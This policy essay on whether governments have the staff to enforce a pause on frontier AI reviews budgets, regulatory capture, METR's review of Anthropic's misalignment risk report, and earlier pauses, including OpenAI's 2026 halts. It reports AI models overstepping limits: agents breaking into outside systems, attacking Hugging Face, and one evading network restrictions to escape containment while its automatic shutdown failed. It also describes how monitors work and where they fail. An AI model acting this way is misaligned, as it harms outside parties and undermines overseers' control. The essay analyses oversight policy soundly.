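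| OpenAI | About $50 billion for compute alone | About 4,000 in 2025 | Stock awards averaging about $1.5 million per employee in 2025 |

The EU figure overstates what Europe has available for a pause, because the AI Office also funds research, promotes AI in industry and coordinates policy. Only one of its units focuses on the safety of the most capable models.

Agencies also need their own chips to do more than send questions to a company's model, for example to train it further in search of hidden abilities. If CAISSI spent its entire budget renting chips at $2 per chip-hour, it could run about 570 of them all year, with nothing left for staff. The British institute can use Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, which it shares with other researchers.

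### CAISSI's year without a director

Some senior researchers will take a large pay cut for work they think is important. The British institute's chief scientist, for example, previously worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But these researchers also want stable leadership, so low pay is not the only obstacle to hiring them.

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation for the resignation. Since then, the head of CAISI's parent institute has also been its acting director. Other staff have left too.

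The center has also stopped publishing its research. In September 2025 it published a detailed comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones, but by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why such reports had stopped. The lack of reports makes it harder for outsiders to judge the center's methods, and probably harder for the center to recruit, since researchers like to publish their work.

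Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an earlier report that three senior officials would move there. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited about six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the move was needed.

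Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen. A pause order would go out faster if the people who understood the evidence worked near the president, but a company fighting the order in court would cite this arrangement as a sign that the decision was political. Moving three senior people out of such a small agency would also leave it with less expertise for testing.

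### What goes wrong when there are too few experts

Officials who don't understand a technology well tend to write rules about what they can measure. Suppose that in August 2026 Congress had tied a pause to faster progress on public benchmarks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup at that point, while Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had set a new, steeper trend. The pause would not have started, even though METR later examined Anthropic's internal records and judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. A regulator relying on such a rule would keep reporting full compliance while models kept improving as quickly as ever.

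Safety work is also hard to tell from capability work, even for specialists. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human judgments of their behavior, partly because they wanted systems to do what people intended. OpenAI later used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. An official reviewing the 2017 research under a pause would have had good reason to approve it.

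Small errors of this kind add up. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed split, companies would use 25% of their compute for safety research and 5% for improving capabilities. If a company labelled capabilities work as safety research and used a fifth of its safety compute for it, it would double the compute it uses to improve capabilities. Outsiders might notice if the regulator approved nearly every request for a safety exemption without giving reasons, or if a company that claimed to use a quarter of its compute for safety research published very little of that research.

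An agency that cannot design its own tests has to use the company's. METR (2026) showed the danger of this in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of employees who used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

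Even a clean survey would not have settled much. If 20 employees all say that a model cannot do their job, 14% of all employees could still disagree, since a sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in twenty. A regulator without a statistician might have read the result as unanimous expert opinion.

Even strong outside testers struggle to replace the company's evidence. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to establish a limit, and METR said it would need to build more hard tasks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten business days to run a small number of its own tests. Anthropic could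 also review and edit METR's summary before both signed off on it. If a government's findings always matched the company's published figures, and the company never disputed them, officials would probably be checking less than they claimed.

Developers also find problems late. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of records, which staff found in August only because they were gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for longer than a six-month pause would last.

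The company was looking for such cases and had every record, so a government would usually learn of them even later. IFP points out that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose July's Hugging Face incident. Outsiders can most easily judge a regulator's ability to detect incidents by checking how long after an incident the regulator learned of it, and from whom. If it usually learns from a company's blog post, it has very little ability to find incidents itself.

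Officials who cannot identify the dangerous activity may ban harmless activities along with it. IFP fears that a frightened public could push politicians into a broad ban on new data centers, which would deprive hospitals and small businesses of computing power while leaving AI companies free to continue research on their existing chips. Blunt rules can also lose political support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill, in 2024 partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how anyone used them.

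Courts can also overturn such an order. American judges expect an agency to examine the relevant evidence and explain its decision. An agency with only four or five people who understand the evidence may not be able to do that within weeks while also running inspections. When expertise is this limited, the government may announce a sweeping order, grant hurried exceptions, and then withdraw or narrow the order, as it did two weeks after it blocked Mythos 5.

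### Depending on the people being regulated

A regulator can be captured without bribery if it gets its information, its training and many of its recruits from the industry, because it may come to see problems as the industry does.

Few people specialize in AI policy, so it is hard to keep them from moving between government and the companies it regulates. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi, Scott Singer and colleagues, examines how California should carry out its frontier AI law. The state relies on companies to design their own risk practices, because they hold much of the expertise, and has government bodies verify what the companies claim. By the time the report came out, one of its writers had gone to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Another writer had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident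 reports. Nothing suggests that any of them did anything wrong, and California needs people with their expertise. But an official who might apply to Anthropic next year has a reason to avoid antagonizing the company.

The same is true of outside evaluators. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for financial auditors, since an accountant who had dated or lived with the people she audited would have a conflict of interest. He also thinks METR has far too few staff for the job. METR has criticized Anthropic bluntly, which is some evidence that friendship has not silenced it. Still, a government that wanted to compel a company would need evidence that did not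 depend on anyone's good character. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety work on the 737 MAX and found out too late what they had missed.

Outsiders can look for signs of regulatory capture by checking where officials work next, who drafted the text of a rule, and whether the regulator ever publishes a finding that a company contests. None of these proves capture alone, but an agency whose last five technical directors all went to the companies they had overseen would deserve some suspicion.

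### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is a good test of how much skilled outsiders can learn. METR assessed whether, as of July, misaligned models (ones with goals their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims to argue that the risk is "low". They start with whether models could do much in secret. Later claims cover the misalignment Anthropic knows about, the kinds it may have missed, and whether monitoring would limit the damage. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up across most situations. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would only be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so the argument depends heavily on such misalignment being absent.

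For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove anything, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

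The most troubling doubt for a government is whether a reviewer would catch a dangerous model. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the reviewer correctly clears 95% of safe models but also clears 60% of dangerous ones. After a favorable review, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to about 7%. If the reviewer cleared 10% of dangerous models instead, it would fall to about 1%. The two reviews could use the same words, so officials need to know how often the reviewer clears dangerous models.

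The argument that models are safe because they are weak also becomes less reliable with each stronger model, and a government would be considering a pause precisely because models were getting stronger. Officials would therefore need to repeat the review for every major model instead of relying on an earlier verdict.

Three people without access to Anthropic's raw data found serious weaknesses in a report of nearly 200 pages, which is somewhat encouraging for small agencies. CAISSI could critically review a company's argument with a handful of good people and a legal right to the unredacted text. Independently establishing that a model is safe is much harder. METR's researchers had much better access when they later studied the pace of research at Anthropic, but they still found that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

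### Money for a bigger agency

IFP proposes giving CAISSI at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has recommended $50–100 million. IFP's figures work out to about $457,000 per person, including computing and other costs. At that rate, CAISSI's current $10 million would pay for about 22 people.

If there were six frontier companies, CAISSI could use a staff of 22 to place three people at each company and keep four to build tests, analyze chip records, write legal findings and run the office. With 184, it could place eight at each company and keep 136. A staff of 22 might be able to count chips, but it could hardly judge whether thousands of experiments were safety research.

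An $84 million budget would equal about 0.17% of what OpenAI has committed to compute in 2026, so cost is not a serious objection. Hiring time is a stronger objection, because CAISSI would need 16 months to reach 184 people if it started with 22 and added ten a month. IFP considers its proposal a minimum and expects managing a response to automated AI research to take substantially more.

IFP thinks the center's autonomy matters more than its size. It wants CAISSI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, which is close to what the White House plan might provide. But IFP would keep the center in the Commerce Department, near the government's chip specialists and the office that runs export controls. It would also let CAISSI send its own staff into the companies and sign contracts with those companies, for example to subsidize computing for alignment teams. Such contracts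 could produce useful research, but an agency would find it awkward to accuse a company of cheating while paying it to do safety work. Separate teams should probably handle the contracts and the inspections.

The House Science Committee has advanced a bill by Representative Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal mandate would make it harder for a president to abolish the center or quietly empty it of staff. Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a separate bill.

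Special pay would help with the most important hires. Federal agencies can already get approval to pay a few people in critical jobs up to about $250,000, a fraction of what OpenAI offers. Equity can be a bigger obstacle than salary. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their finances, so a researcher who had left OpenAI with millions in stock would have to stay off OpenAI's case or sell the shares, which can be hard to do quickly when a company is private. Congress could create an exception, but then an inspector's wealth could depend on the company she was inspecting.

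### Private auditors and who pays them

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would rely on independent verification organizations instead of a large agency. Private auditors can hire faster and pay higher salaries than a government agency can, and they can move people between companies as the work requires.

Companies that choose their own auditors may pick the ones who give them the least trouble. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits at several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was complying, and the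 factories cut their pollution.

AI auditing is harder than pollution auditing, where an inspector can repeat a reading and get a definite number. The regulator could still copy the payment system by choosing each company's auditor and paying for the work from a levy on compute. A levy of 0.2% on OpenAI's compute spending alone would raise $100 million a year, more than IFP wants for the whole of CAISI. American public companies already pay a levy that funds a board to inspect their financial auditors.

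METR does not take payment from Anthropic for its assessments, but unpaid assessment is difficult to scale up. Anthropic sensibly says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. One of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, also has a business group that helps clients adopt Claude. Accenture is large enough to survive without that business, but a regulator choosing the auditor would probably pick a different firm.

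Qualified auditors are also scarce. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other specialist organizations are small. If the government suddenly required every frontier company to have a full team of auditors, some companies would get auditors who had learned the subject only a few months earlier. Licensing would keep out the worst of them only if the licensing agency had enough experts to tell good auditors from bad ones. A government that uses private auditors therefore needs fewer specialists of its own, but it still needs some.

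*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate urgent concerns. During a 90-day halt, the first quarterly report might arrive just as the order expired. Escalation would therefore matter more than the reports, and an auditor who found a forbidden training run should be able to call the regulator the same day without the company's permission.

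Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organizing the work around specific safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or prove false. This would suit a pause well, because an auditor can investigate, and a court can understand, a claim such as "No exempt chip ran capabilities research in March." Apollo Research also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. A statute could address the last problem by requiring the regulator to respond in writing to every serious finding.

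### Borrowed staff and AI reviewers

Governments can also borrow experts. Under an existing US program, universities and nonprofits can lend people to federal agencies for up to two years, and the loan can be extended. The program doesn't cover staff from for-profit companies, where most of the relevant knowledge is, but Congress could expand it to include them. A pause might make borrowing easier, because some of the companies' best researchers would have less to do.

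An engineer on loan from Anthropic should not inspect Anthropic, where she has friends and perhaps a job to return to. She should not inspect OpenAI either, because she might learn its secrets and bring them back to Anthropic. She could instead teach government staff how training runs work, build tests, or explain what a company could hide in its logs.

IFP's idea of sending government employees into the companies avoids the question of who employs the inspectors, but they may still become too sympathetic to the companies. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its failures, and he found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating inspectors every year or so would make this less likely, but they would leave soon after they had learned their way around.

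AI models could take over much of the routine reading. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed more than 380 working years. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

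That is impressive, but the first search had failed because it left out a relevant set of records. A regulator would need people who knew which records a company kept and could notice when some were missing. It would also have to trust the reviewing model. Anthropic's risk report includes a review by Claude of the company's risk assessment. Such a review might catch weak arguments, but Claude's approval is poor evidence that Claude itself is not misaligned. A regulator could use a model from a different developer and plant known violations in the records to measure how many it caught. If it found 90 of 100, officials would have a rough idea of what share of violations they were missing, although real violators might hide their work more cleverly.

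### Simple rules or expert judgment

A regulator with few experts could choose a rule that needs few, such as requiring companies to use all their compute for external inference, meaning serving customers. An inspector who finds 18,000 chips doing something else does not need to judge whether the model is dangerous. A small team could apply the rule consistently across companies, and a judge could understand the team's decisions.

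IFP prefers a more selective approach. It would have experts identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm, set thresholds through careful analysis, and shift resources away from those activities only when a company crosses a threshold. If the analysis were good, this would avoid stopping much harmless and useful work. A rule based on chip counts can't do this, because it applies equally to a run that might produce a model capable of dangerous hacking and a run that might produce one that translates better.

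METR has some of the best outside evaluators in the world, and they could not confidently rule out misalignment at Anthropic. This is a strong argument against relying on expert judgment alone. Under that kind of uncertainty, development continues if the law requires officials to prove danger before they act, but stops if companies have to prove safety. While the science is this immature, who carries the burden of proof may affect the outcome more than how good the experts are.

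Simple rules do not remove the need for judgment for long, either. An order to use all compute for serving customers would also stop most alignment research, and companies would soon ask for exceptions. If they filed 200 requests a week and each took an expert two days to assess, the work would occupy 80 full-time experts. An agency of 22 would have to refuse nearly everything or approve requests it had not properly read, while an agency of 184 could barely keep up.

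A government with few experts should therefore start with the simple halt and allow only as many exceptions as its staff can check. It could first allow work that is easy to verify, such as monitoring existing models for misuse, and accept more complicated research as it hired people. Some valuable safety work would have to wait. With its present budget, CAISSI could probably help enforce a crude halt for a few months if it borrowed inspectors from other agencies, but it could not run the 15% cap on capabilities research that Larsen and Dean propose, or a system of thresholds based on assessed risk. Hiring would have to begin well before any order, because a top-secret clearance often takes six months or more. An expert recruited on the first day of a six-month pause might not see the classified evidence until the pause was over.

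## What pauses already carried out show

No government has yet ordered a pause on frontier AI. But the US government has stopped other dangerous work, and in 2026 two AI companies held back some of their own. These cases show how exemptions, deadlines and inspections work, but none involved a legal order to halt development across a whole private industry.

| | Virus research, 2014–2017 | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–2020 | OpenAI, July–October 2026 | Anthropic, from November 2026 | Cryptography, late 2026 |
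|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | White House | Federal Aviation Administration | The company | The company | US officials, reportedly |
| Authority | Control of federal grants | Aviation safety law | Its own safety policy | Its own decision | None made public |
| What stopped | Some experiments on three kinds of virus | Passenger flights | Some reinforcement learning, later all training of the top models | Pretraining of the next model | AI work on breaking encryption |
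| Who checked | Funding agencies | Government inspectors | The company | The company | Unknown |
| Use of the time | A risk study and a new review system | Software repairs and pilot training | Security and monitoring | Security and alignment | Warnings to replace old encryption |
| How it ended | New review system after 38 months | Return to service after 20 months | Restarts after two weeks and after 11 days | January 2027 at the earliest | No announced end |

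### Cutting off money for virus research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, to learn how it might change in nature. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that a laboratory accident with such a virus could start a pandemic. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year.

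On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that seemed likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious through the air. It also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. This followed a summer of accidents in the government's own laboratories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room in Maryland. The White House didn't need a new law for either step, because federal agencies have wide discretion over which research they pay for.

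Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said that the pause stopped 21 projects and that the agency later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The MERS researchers had a good case because ordinary mice do not catch the virus, so they had to adapt it to mice before they could test treatments. An AI regulator would probably find a similar share of good cases among its exemption requests, but it would have to judge thousands of experiments instead of 21.

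The NIH also let some work continue under conditions. In 2016 it allowed EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, to keep combining parts of bat coronaviruses. If a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, EcoHealth had to stop and tell the agency. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the altered viruses had become sicker than expected and that EcoHealth had not reported this right away. EcoHealth disputed this. An order that let a company train a model until its test scores passed a set limit would also depend on the company's honesty.

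Officials used the pause to commission a study of the risks. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, received about $1 million and produced a draft of more than 1,000 pages in December 2015. The draft mostly compared risky experiments with ordinary ones, because the data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes were too poor to estimate the absolute risk reliably. A federal advisory board drew on the study and concluded in May 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The study and the board's advice took 19 months, and officials took another 19 months to turn the advice into a policy and lift the pause. A six-month AI pause that began with a similar study would end long before the draft was finished.

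Under the new policy, NIH staff referred the most dangerous proposals to a committee in the Department of Health and Human Services. In more than five years, up to early 2023, the committee reviewed three projects. The number may be low because few proposals were dangerous enough to need review. Unclear guidance may also have limited referrals, since staff would have referred almost nothing if they read the policy narrowly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the department had never explained how staff should decide whether they could "reasonably anticipate" a more dangerous virus.

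In May 2024 the Biden administration published a stricter policy, to take effect a year later. On May 5, 2025, the day before it took effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a replacement policy. More than ten years after the first pause, the government was again stopping experiments while it worked out which ones were too dangerous. By July the NIH had suspended dozens of studies. Officials missed the 120-day deadline Trump had set for writing the new policy.

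Officials would face much the same problem of definition in AI. They had to decide in advance which experiments would produce a dangerous virus, and they would have to predict which training runs would produce a dangerous model. But they could not enforce an AI pause by withholding funding, because the US government pays for much of the academic research on dangerous viruses and almost none of the research at OpenAI or Anthropic. Even in virology, the government's control over funding did not reach every experiment. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the omicron variant with an earlier strain of the Covid-19 virus, and the university said it had no obligation to tell the NIH beforehand because it had paid for the experiments itself.

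### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had much stronger power over Boeing, because airlines cannot legally fly a plane that the agency has grounded. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

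The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash. Its staff estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the malfunction and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. China grounded the MAX the next day and Europe soon followed. The FAA waited until March 13, when satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. Grounding the plane then took only an emergency order under existing law. So a regulator with a clear legal power, an expert forecast and a recent disaster still waited for a second one. An AI regulator with weaker evidence would find it even harder to act early.

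The FAA had also relied heavily on Boeing to certify the plane. An office of fewer than 50 FAA employees oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work on the agency's behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, by late 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the MAX met safety rules. Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know did not learn of the change. The FAA had too few people to notice what Boeing left out, though it made sense to use the knowledge of Boeing's engineers, who understood the plane best.

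The FAA took back much of this work during the grounding. It required new software that compared two sensors and could not push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing also had to separate some wiring and revise the flight manuals, and pilots had to train in a simulator. Airlines had to test the sensors and fly each stored plane without passengers before returning it to service. In September 2020 the FAA's administrator, a former airline pilot, flew the plane himself. The agency lifted the order that November, although Boeing had at first expected to deliver its software fix within weeks.

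The FAA's staff spent roughly 60,000 hours on the review, or about 30 working years. An AI agency with 22 employees would need about 16 months to do that much work, even if it did nothing else. The FAA was examining one model of plane from one manufacturer, with a fault that investigators had already found. Each frontier AI company has its own models and training methods, so a fix for one company's models might not work for another's. Nobody has traced misalignment in AI models to one specific fault, so regulators could not just list the parts that need fixing.

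An inspector would also have more trouble finding violations of an AI pause than of the MAX grounding. Airlines had 387 MAX planes when the grounding began, and anyone with a flight-tracking website could have noticed one carrying passengers. A forbidden training run can look like ordinary computing from outside the building.

The FAA grounded a finished plane while Boeing's engineers kept working on it. A pause on frontier AI would stop development while people kept using existing models. Boeing lost billions of dollars because it could not deliver planes, so it had a strong reason to satisfy the FAA. An AI company that could still sell its current models would lose less and might be willing to wait for a friendlier government.

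Boeing also kept building the MAX until January 2020 and had about 450 undelivered planes in storage when the grounding order ended. That stockpile resembles a compute overhang, but the FAA could manage it by having its own inspectors approve each plane before delivery. Inspectors could not approve each idea that AI researchers accumulated during a pause, though a regulator could review the first large training runs that used those ideas.

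The FAA has since imposed something closer to pacing. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency capped production at 38 planes a month and did not raise the limit until October 2025. It could enforce the cap because it could count the planes and Boeing could not deliver one without a certificate. A licensing law for AI could give regulators similar leverage if it covered training.

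### OpenAI stops training twice

In 2026, OpenAI showed that a frontier company can stop much of its training at short notice. On July 20 it discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then went through the jobs one by one, restarting some under new controls and redesigning others. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published this account on August 18. OpenAI listed no halt to pretraining.

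On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. The company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy behind this decision, requires safeguards for such a model during development, not just before release. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them under the oversight of a board committee. The policy applies earlier than a release block would, but the people who decide whether a pause is necessary also run the company that would lose money from it.

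On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had met the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the same day it would soon release Astra broadly, with its strongest cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers. This announcement came less than four weeks after OpenAI had announced the slowdown. The new safeguards may have justified the release, but OpenAI did not need approval from any outside body.

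OpenAI spent much of the time on security and monitoring. It isolated risky jobs from the internet and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It also expanded a monitoring system in which small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. At that rate, monitoring inference on 50,000 chips would take another 10,000 chips. A government that exempted monitoring from a pause would have to allow a good deal of computing that does not serve customers.

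These improvements did not prevent another escape. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on September 20 an agent without permission to use the internet found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A government that orders a pause assumes that companies can switch off their own systems. Inspectors should test this by having each company practice a shutdown while they watch.

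The second pause was broader. It covered training, evaluations and any use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools. OpenAI decided to restart only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system. It also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and to start a new run with better alignment training instead. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

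OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). If so, the pause began on September 20, five days before OpenAI announced it. The company first said on October 23 that training had restarted, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A competitor willing to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have learned of the restart three weeks late.

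Nobody outside the company could check the pauses while they lasted. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that online commenters asked what evidence the public would ever see that OpenAI had finished its security work. One suspected that AI companies might start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference. OpenAI's strong commercial reasons not to slow down count against that suspicion. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and some of its investors were already disappointed. But Altman said new models would still arrive soon and the delay would affect later ones, so customers may hardly have noticed.

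The best outside evidence came from traces the agents left on other people's computers. Transluce, for example, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. A training run that stayed inside OpenAI's data centers would have left no such traces. OpenAI's first outside assessors started in November, after both pauses had ended.

The most encouraging part of this history for a government is that OpenAI could separate the jobs that had to stop from those that could safely continue. But its engineers knew what each job was for, wanted the sorting to succeed, and were fixing known security holes. A government worried about the pace of AI development in general would have no comparable repair to mark the end of a pause, and it would be dealing with companies that disagreed about whether to stop at all.

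### Why six weeks might gain only a few days

No incident prompted Anthropic's pauses. In November, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse.

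The AI Futures Project modeled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. An example with invented numbers, not the group's own, shows how the effect could be so small. Suppose that pretraining accounts for a quarter of Anthropic's progress, and that the rest comes from experiments, reinforcement learning and other work that continues as usual. The 42-day delay then sets the company back about ten and a half days. If its researchers make up half of that by using the free chips for other experiments, about five days remain. If there is also a 50% chance that a competitor would reach the dangerous capabilities first anyway, the average delay to those capabilities is about two and a half days.

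A government order could achieve more than this estimate suggests, because it could stop the experiments as well as the pretraining and apply to every company at once. That would remove most of the reductions in this example. Larsen and Dean's estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research would delay an intelligence explosion by a year is far larger for the same reason. But officials would be making a serious mistake if they counted a company's voluntary delay as six weeks of extra time for themselves.

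The delay may have other benefits. A company that fixes its security before it trains a stronger model is safer than one that does so after, even if both reach the same capabilities in the same month. Amodei believes that good practices spread because companies compete for researchers who care about them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. If OpenAI and Google responded by delaying their own training, the effect could be much larger than a delay of a few days.

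Competitors would find it hard to arrange this openly. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by late September. A government order would avoid that difficulty and take the decision to restart away from the company. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but for now Anthropic alone would make that judgment.

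### The reported request to stop work on breaking encryption

The US government may have come closest to pausing AI research with a request that it has never published. Encryption protects online banking and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their AI was progressing much faster on this mathematics than expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work.

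The New York Times reported on December 3 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their research on cryptography. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes the story, the agency made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work left to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on December 8 that the agency was disputing these accounts. The public therefore cannot be sure exactly what officials asked for or what legal power they had in mind.

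It is also unclear, VandeHei reports, whether all the companies paused. OpenAI seems to have stopped at least some work. In mid-November its chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told researchers not to use the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet." Faisal does not say whether Chen was responding to the NSA. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers about a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, and said the attack would need a quantum computer. Anthropic may have declined to pause, it may have finished the papers before the request, or the NSA may have been worried about something else.

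On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

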